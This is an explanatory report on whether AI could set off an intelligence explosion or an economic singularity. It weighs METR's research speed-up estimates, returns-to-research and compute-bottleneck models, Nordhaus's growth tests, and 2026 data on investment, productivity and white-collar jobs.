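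The 12-fold figure is compatible with METR's factor of two. If researchers worked 12 times faster, research would go 12^½, or about 3.5, times as fast, and overall progress about 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. That is above METR's main estimate but within the range it considered plausible.

Some economists think that compute limits research so tightly that more labour would hardly speed it up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strong form of this view, because progress sped up when labour accelerated but compute did not. This argument holds only if AI caused most of the speed-up, and the case for that rests on the redacted evidence. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later, so the acceleration may not last.

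### Can AI do the research itself?

So far, AI speeds up research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". To do more than help, AI would have to come up with good ideas and recognise which ones are worth pursuing. The evidence is encouraging about its ability to come up with good ideas, but not about its ability to recognise which to pursue.

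In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

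The agents did real research and beat professional researchers at it. But the problems suited AI for much the same reasons that famous conjectures do. An agent could tell quickly and with few resources whether an idea had worked, and people had already decided that these ten failures were worth fixing.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement without that kind of feedback. In their benchmark, TASTE, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the one it thinks experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20, so even the best model may be little better than chance.

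Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With only 92 pairs, the results don't show that judgement has got worse, but they also show no sign of the rapid improvement seen on other benchmarks. In the same month, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models had designed for them were useful.

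TASTE relies on experts' preferences, which don't establish which project would have succeeded. People match those preferences only 77% of the time, so some of the pairs must be close calls. Proposals for safety research may also be harder to compare than proposals for making a model more capable, whose results can eventually be measured on a benchmark.

How much weak judgement slows research depends on how much time and compute each experiment takes. Suppose ideas come in pairs, one good and one worthless, and a laboratory tests whichever its adviser picks. Over 100 pairs, people who choose correctly 77% of the time find 77 good ideas, and an AI that is right 60% of the time finds 60. The AI needs about 128 tests to find as many as the people. The extra 28 hardly matter if each test takes an hour on a few chips, and an AI that can run them day and night will soon be ahead. But if each test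 is a large training run that takes weeks, the extra tests waste a lot of compute, and the laboratory would do better to let its researchers choose.

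## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

If AI took over all of AI research, including the choice of experiments, progress would speed up at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Progress might then slow as the easier discoveries ran out. In the model economists use for this question, which effect is stronger depends on two numbers that several researchers have tried to measure.

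### Two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in the economy as a whole. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of AI software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. E is research effort, and the constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

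As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then each time the software doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6 = 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 2^(−0.5) = 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 7%, so each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten take seven and a half months, the next ten take half as long, and infinitely many fit into 15 months.

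If β rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and A never becomes infinite. This is often called a fizzle, but it can start fast. If the first doubling takes a month, the software improves about 170-fold in the first year. With β = 0.5, it would improve about 12-million-fold if nothing else limited it.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times the software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio is 1.2 in the first example and 0.75 in the second, and progress accelerates only if it is above 1.

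### Measuring the returns

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the returns to research equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. One can therefore estimate the returns from the history of human research, assuming that new ideas will be as hard for AI researchers to find as they were for people.

The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) came from computer chess. Since 2013, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, had measured how much their new versions improved, and they test changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day to measure effort. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives returns of 0.83, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a value above 1. Simply dividing the two growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times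 as much.

For four other kinds of software, the researchers had far less data. They had only one average rate of improvement for each, and a count of the people who had published papers in the field. The rate for SAT solvers, which are programs for logic problems, was an assumption based on another paper's statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Hardware classically doubles in efficiency every two years, so they assumed the algorithms had too.

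The table compares their results with newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The intervals are 95% for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate, and 90% for the rest.

| Software | Source | Returns | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
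| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

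Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the intervals include 1. The results are also less independent than the number of rows suggests. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relied largely on the figures from Erdil and colleagues to argue that the returns are probably above 1. It gave most weight to the estimate for computer vision, which it considered the closest of the five fields to today's leading AI, and added that this estimate counts gains in efficiency but not new abilities. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), drew heavily on the same figures.

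Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such estimates are fragile. Their figure of 1.89 for language models uses the number of published papers as the measure of effort. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, they estimated annual growth, in natural logarithms, at 1.1 for software, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute. With a weight of about two-thirds on compute, this gives returns of about 0.96, which is on the other side of the threshold. They suspect that the true returns are higher than they measured, because AI companies use ideas from university research, where staff and compute have grown more slowly.

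### More researchers or better ones

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better AI research than one of the field's leaders. Unlike Jones's model, his therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

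An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. If AI needs less compute to run but some tasks still require people, those tasks eventually limit the pace of everything else. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much compute as before, the company spreads the same chips over more work and gains no extra researchers.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion, and considers it a more robust result that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, which makes it the likelier obstacle.

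Both figures behind that conclusion are open to doubt. The efficiency figure comes from dividing one growth rate by another, 0.92 by 0.86, the same shortcut that was wrong by a factor of almost three for chess. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But deciding which experiment to run may take a person only a few minutes, and AI can still be bad at it. If people still have to make such decisions, capability could be the tighter limit after all.

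### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Many economists regard this as the main obstacle to an explosion, because an idea for training AI is worth little until someone has tested it. The Cobb–Douglas formula from the previous section, with an exponent of one half on each input, lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit, although ever less efficiently. Here is a formula in which the two substitute poorly:

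E = 1 / (½ × 1/L + ½ × 1/K)

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, effort rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82. With unlimited labour, the first term vanishes and effort reaches 2, only twice its starting level, because the AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experimental results.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in this formula and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas one. The table shows research effort when compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal weights.

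| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.99 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited |

The middle column shows the case from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The three columns hardly differ in the first row, where AI has only doubled research labour, so data from that stage are almost no use for predicting how much a hundredfold increase would help.

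Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case people could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires the original condition that λ exceed β.

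At exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by labour's weight before the comparison. With equal weights, the λ of 0.6 in the explosive example counts as only 0.3, and progress slows instead, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, leaving one-third for labour. This divides the returns by three and puts all their estimates below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

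Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if companies can easily replace one input with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards compute. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

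They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the best AI models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their equations don't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. The assumed share may also be far too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went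 to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

### How an explosion might get round it

If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs then grow with A, so the condition returns to λ > β, however poorly one substitutes for the other. Forethought points out that past improvements in algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient.

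Whether efficiency gains let a company run more experiments depends on how large each experiment has to be. If results from small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, the company can run more experiments on the same chips as each one needs less computing. If a method has to be tested at nearly the size of the best models, the number of tests stays the same, because the company also uses its efficiency gains to make its best models better, and each test takes up the same share of the chips as before.

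AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff. If the elasticity were as low as 0.5, labour should by now be the bottleneck and more chips should hardly help, yet the companies keep buying them. This is good evidence against the simple formula, but weaker evidence against the version with large experiments, because training runs have grown as well and a company may not be able to run more large experiments now than it could ten years ago.

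Good judgement could save compute too. In the previous section's example, people needed 100 tests to find 77 good ideas, and a perfect judge would need 77. That saves less than a quarter of the compute, but half the ideas in that example were good. If only one in twenty of the ideas people test is good, perfect judgement would find twenty times as many good ideas with the same compute. This gain is hypothetical for now, because AI is still worse than people at judging research.

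### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic strongly changed Davidson's view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his view of whether progress will keep accelerating once it has.

His reasoning on the date was simple. AI was already better at AI research than he had realised, and it was improving faster, so there was less distance left to cover and AI was covering it more quickly. An explosion requires something more, because each round of improvement has to produce a bigger one. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages:

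1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour produces more research effort, although compute is fixed.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

He now considers the first stage much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour. He changed his view of the second stage only slightly, because compute could still become a bottleneck later.

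The table of elasticities supports his caution. METR guessed that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is proportional to research effort, that speed-up is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5, but it would require 5.7 times the labour. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress 1.85 times as fast. Both speed-ups are below the ceiling of 2 for that elasticity. But if research supplied only two-thirds of earlier progress, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of 2.05 to produce METR's speed-up, which is just above the ceiling. METR's figures are therefore only just compatible with a bottleneck that is about to stop the acceleration.

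Davidson now thinks the third stage is a little stronger than he had estimated, because some of the recent speed-up came from discoveries such as better reinforcement learning rather than from greater effort. He adds that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this stage by more, since something else must have caused it. But a single major discovery can make returns look high for a year or two. If the next one is harder to find, the average return over a longer period may be no better than before.

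Cunningham and colleagues had tried to quantify much the same loop in September. They assumed returns to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They then used past models to estimate how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises as software improves. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

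To test this, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had not raised productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had raised it fourfold by Opus 4.8, using the gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 9% per point, compounded. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and it applies only to labour. If labour is half of research, total research effort would only double, which is a little over 4% per point.

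They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger, and later figures suggest the same. If the models improved by about eight points while the gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold, and research effort rose as fast as labour, each point would have raised research effort by 15%. But research effort probably rose more slowly than labour, because compute did not speed up too.

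The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns easily cover the range from 0.5 to 1.5. The threshold would be about 31% a point with returns of 0.5 and about 10% a point with returns of 1.5.

Another doubt about the whole calculation is that many of the best ideas in AI help large models much more than small ones. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older models with and without particular innovations and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If companies could not train larger models, most gains of this kind might never appear. Davidson takes the possibility seriously, though he notes that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic.

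AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. Progress would then speed up until the other algorithms limited it, so a year or two of rising growth would be weak evidence of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new ones.

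Davidson concludes that it "could go either way", but he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

### Chips, power and training time

Fixed compute is a simplifying assumption. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More chips let developers run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger models, so growing compute makes an explosion easier. Better AI also earns its developer more money, which buys more chips.

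Yet this second loop depends on factories, power stations and investors, and these cannot speed up as quickly as software. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be over 1,000 times as large after six years. Better chips would supply part of that increase, but the rest would need enormous amounts of electricity and capital. Local opposition is also slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute grew more slowly, software progress would probably slow too, and AI would have to make up for that loss before it could produce any acceleration.

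Training takes time as well. If each new model needs three months of training, a company can't produce a new generation every week, however clever its AI researchers are. Forethought suggests using some of the gains in efficiency to shorten the training runs. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company can use the whole gain to train a better model in the same three months, or train one with twice the effective compute in six weeks. The second option gives up some capability so that the next round can start sooner. AI can also improve the tools and instructions around a model without retraining it. With these workarounds, training time would still slow an explosion but would not necessarily prevent it.

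Experiments also take a minimum amount of time. Ho and Whitfill point out that in Jones's model, enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost instantly. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for the first experiment to finish before designing the second.

Finally, software can't improve forever. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the chip better. Other parts of AI have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have far to go, but nobody knows how far. The room left for improvement matters as much as the exponents do. If AI software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching its limits, and the first doubling took a month, it would reach them in seven and a half months in the explosive example and in about 20 months in the fizzle.

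## Does the economy show signs of a singularity?

Economists who use "singularity" to mean a break in growth can look for one in statistics on output, wages and investment. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, proposed tests for such a break in a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data stop around 2015, long before AI could do much office work. Evidence from 2026 shows an enormous investment boom and weak white-collar hiring, but little sign that AI has made the economy as a whole more productive.

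### How growth could accelerate without faster innovation

The model in Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other is labour, which stands for everything that doesn't. If the amount of labour is constant, then:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality, and α is capital's share of national income. If effective capital grows by 12% a year, output grows by 4.8% when α is 40% and by 9.6% when α is 80%. If α rises, growth can therefore rise even while innovation continues at the same rate. A richer economy also invests more, so capital grows faster, which raises output growth again.

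Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also matters for the compute bottleneck. The table shows an economy in which capital and labour start with equal shares and only effective capital grows.

| Effective capital | Output (elasticity 0.5) | Capital's share (elasticity 0.5) | Output (elasticity 1.25) | Capital's share (elasticity 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
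| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 3.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1% | 17 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 96 | 80% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, output can at most double, as with research effort under fixed compute in the previous section. If the elasticity is above 1, capital keeps replacing labour and growth keeps rising.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improved by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Output never becomes infinite, but its growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output grows faster than any ordinary exponential. Nordhaus put the singularity at the point where the economy grows by more than 20% a year, which happened in the simulation at about the time capital's share passed 80%.

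Workers in the simulation get richer even as their share of income shrinks towards zero. Output grows so much that wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus derived predictions from the model and checked them against American data. These are the six tests in the 2017 version:

| What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 and too uncertain to tell which side they are on | Ambiguous |
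| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed, with about 100 years to go |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share was rising, especially for intellectual property | Passed, with more than 100 years to go |
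| Productivity speeds up outside the information technology industry | No broad speed-up had occurred by 2014 | Failed |

The whole model depends on the elasticity, and the data provide little evidence of its value. Nordhaus found some evidence that information capital in particular replaces other inputs easily, with an elasticity above 1. But the elasticity for computers and other equipment may have been below 1 since 2000.

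He added the last test because Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If statisticians had underestimated how fast computers were improving, the industries that bought them would have seemed to produce much more from the same inputs, but they did not.

Nordhaus extended the two trends that passed his tests, assuming each would continue in a straight line. Capital's share was roughly 40%, and rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. In the introduction to the published version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the conclusion tentative and offers the tests as early warning signs.

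Other versions of the paper also test wages and the price of capital. According to a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, neither test indicated an approaching singularity, because wage growth was slowing when it should have been accelerating, and capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the data contradicted this particular theory. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he noted that four of the six predictions in the version he read had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. But he added that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better. If the model is wrong, its failure in Nordhaus's tests is evidence against a singularity that comes about in this way, but much weaker evidence against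 one that starts with AI doing AI research, which the model leaves out.

One participant in the forum discussion also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data. The straight-line extrapolations make this problem worse. In his model with an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% when effective capital per worker grows about 7,800-fold. That takes 79 years if effective capital grows by 12% a year, but only 22 years at 50%. So the estimate of a century depends on information technology continuing to spread and improve at roughly its old pace, and whether it will is the main point in dispute.

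### Productivity and investment in 2026

American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, so the economy no longer fails the productivity test as clearly as it did. But AI does not seem to be the main reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They judged AI's effect on productivity so far to be small and noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of this work by June 2026, so it offers little evidence about the models released that autumn.

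The economist Jason Furman was only slightly more positive in November. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote that he believed AI was beginning to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large".

Investment has changed far more. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that this spending will average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, motorway or telecommunications booms took. All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

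Information capital is taking a larger share of investment, which is the kind of shift Nordhaus's model predicts. But companies invest based on what they expect AI to earn, and they may be wrong. The railway boom also drew enormous investment without leading to a singularity.

The boom has added little to American output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. The construction boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the construction and share-price booms raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

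To get the 0.6%, Furman counted the extra demand from building data centres and from higher share prices, and deliberately left out any gains from using AI. The figure therefore does not measure how much more the economy can produce because of AI. A boom in building hotels could have had a similar effect on demand. A singularity would require AI to increase what the economy can produce, and to do so faster each year.

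The stock market is at best indirect evidence on capital's share of income. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's launch. Investors evidently expect large profits from AI, which would raise capital's share if they arrived. But Nordhaus's old trend would have raised the share by about five percentage points between 2015 and 2026 anyway, so only a larger rise would suggest an acceleration.

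### The missing white-collar jobs

The effect on workers, if there is one, is clearest in hiring. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off.

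The study names AI as a possible cause, which fits the pattern because a firm whose staff get more done with AI can choose not to replace people who leave. But AI can hardly have started the decline, since in April 2023 the best model, GPT-4, had been out for only a month and had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. There are other possible causes: interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

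Evidence on particular groups points more directly to AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data showing that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession. Programming is what AI does best, so one would expect the first effects there, but the pandemic hiring boom had also been especially strong in that field. Carollo and colleagues found some effect of AI on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but described its overall effects on the labour market as small and mixed.

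A singularity would not necessarily reduce employment. In Nordhaus's basic simulation, everyone keeps working and wages soar. He also considered an economy with two kinds of worker, one of which computers can replace perfectly. The replaceable workers' wages would fall as fast as the price of computing, and they might leave the labour market, while the other workers' wages would rise. A fall in white-collar jobs alongside growth elsewhere looks a little like this second case.

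But such a change can also happen without a singularity. In the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once were in great demand, and the young John D. Rockefeller was one of them. Mechanical calculators made the skill worthless soon after 1900, and the economy kept growing at about its usual rate. Job losses in one kind of work are evidence that machines can do that work, but a singularity in the economists' sense requires machines to take over most other kinds too.

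### What interest rates might reveal

Output and employment show what AI has already done. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to test what people expect it to do. Someone who expects to be many times richer in 20 years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects AI to kill everyone before then. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to attract money. Those rates were low at the time, and the three economists concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world within the next 30 years.

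The argument rests on a standard formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

The formula assumes that people are certain about future growth, and the test is much weaker if they aren't. Suppose they expect growth of 2% a year, with some chance that it will jump to 30% after ten years and stay there. With the same values of ρ and γ, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be:

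| Chance of the jump | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| Certain | 21.7% |

A 10% chance has little effect because people value the bond mainly for the futures in which they still need the money. It lowers the bond's value to them by roughly a tenth, or about a third of a percentage point a year over 30 years.

In 2025 the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was roughly 2.5%, about a percentage point higher than when the three economists proposed the test. That is far too low to suggest that savers were confident of explosive growth. It doesn't rule out that they gave it a one-in-ten chance, because nobody knows ρ and γ precisely enough to detect the small effect this would have on the yield.

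AI investment can push interest rates up even if nobody expects a singularity. Furman points out that the data centre boom came when the economy was already at full employment and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target. In these conditions, the extra demand from companies building so much at once leads the central bank to raise rates.

People might also respond to a coming singularity by saving more. An office worker who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save, as does anyone who wants to buy shares in AI companies before their prices soar. If enough people did so, interest rates could stay low even if everyone expected explosive growth. The market could also be wrong, since an investor who knew that growth would explode in 15 years might have to wait a long time for a bet on higher rates to pay off.

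Nordhaus predicted the opposite of what the test assumes. He wrote that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulates. This is hard to reconcile with his equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and should earn a higher return. Still, the test is hard to rely on when economists disagree about whether the indicator should rise or fall.

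### Will people keep spending more on computing?

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the main question is how much more computing people want as it gets cheaper. In October 2026, he reposted a review of Kurzweil's book he had written 21 years earlier in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), because he thought it already contained the analysis the current debate needed. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always 20 years away.

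The original argument, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly demand responds to a fall in price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41% more on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

If the elasticity is below 1, computing eventually becomes almost free but has almost no effect on growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then improves at the speed of computing. Quiggin's example was digital communications, where he estimated that progress rose from 4% or 5% a year to 70% after about 1990. Growth can continue at about 3% a year, as it had for decades, only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a knife-edge,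 because a small change in either direction leads to a very different outcome.

Nordhaus examined a similar question using American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those that got cheaper fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share, however, rose as its prices fell, although he found no consistent evidence that demand for it was elastic. He concluded, less dramatically than Quiggin, that even very elastic demand could only raise growth to the pace of the fastest-improving industry, and that unlimited acceleration would require computers to replace other inputs in production.

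In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, from late November 2026, Quiggin considered two possible outcomes for AI. If superintelligent agents are developed, AI could grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave most others largely unchanged, and most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible and linked to a chart of flattening spending on AI, but said nobody could tell for sure.

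If spending stays flat while prices fall, the elasticity is about 1, so the chart would put AI right at the threshold. The elasticity could also change as AI improves. A cheaper chatbot has a limited number of uses, but an AI that could do any office job would compete for the money employers now spend on office workers' salaries.

### Do economic data lag?

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion do not see any of these figures as evidence against it. As the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the intelligence explosion comes first and the economy changes last, so ordinary growth now is what they would expect.

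Nordhaus's paper contains an example of why the change might come late. Reducing an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and reducing it to zero makes output per pilot infinite. An economy in which AI does most of every job but still needs a person for the rest might therefore show only moderate gains until shortly before the last people become unnecessary.

The opposing view is that a singularity must show up in economic output. Nordhaus insisted that progress in any activity be weighted by that activity's economic value. Proving theorems is a tiny part of the economy, while caring for patients and building houses are large parts. AI also still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, doesn't require any change in output to say that a singularity has begun. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age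 of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying in September that it had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson said he still unloaded his own dishwasher but did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

Nordhaus's standard is right for the economists' kind of singularity. By that standard, there was none in 2026, and no argument about lags can change this. The lack of a trace in the economy is only weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is near. If productivity figures like those of 2026 were 90% likely with an explosion two years away and 99% likely with one decades away, seeing them should raise the odds of the later date over the earlier one by only a tenth.

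Steady growth in the past is also not a strong reason to expect steady growth in future. One argument against explosive growth this century extrapolates from the past to predict that the world economy will grow by about 3% a year until 2100. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* examined this argument and found no good reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth.

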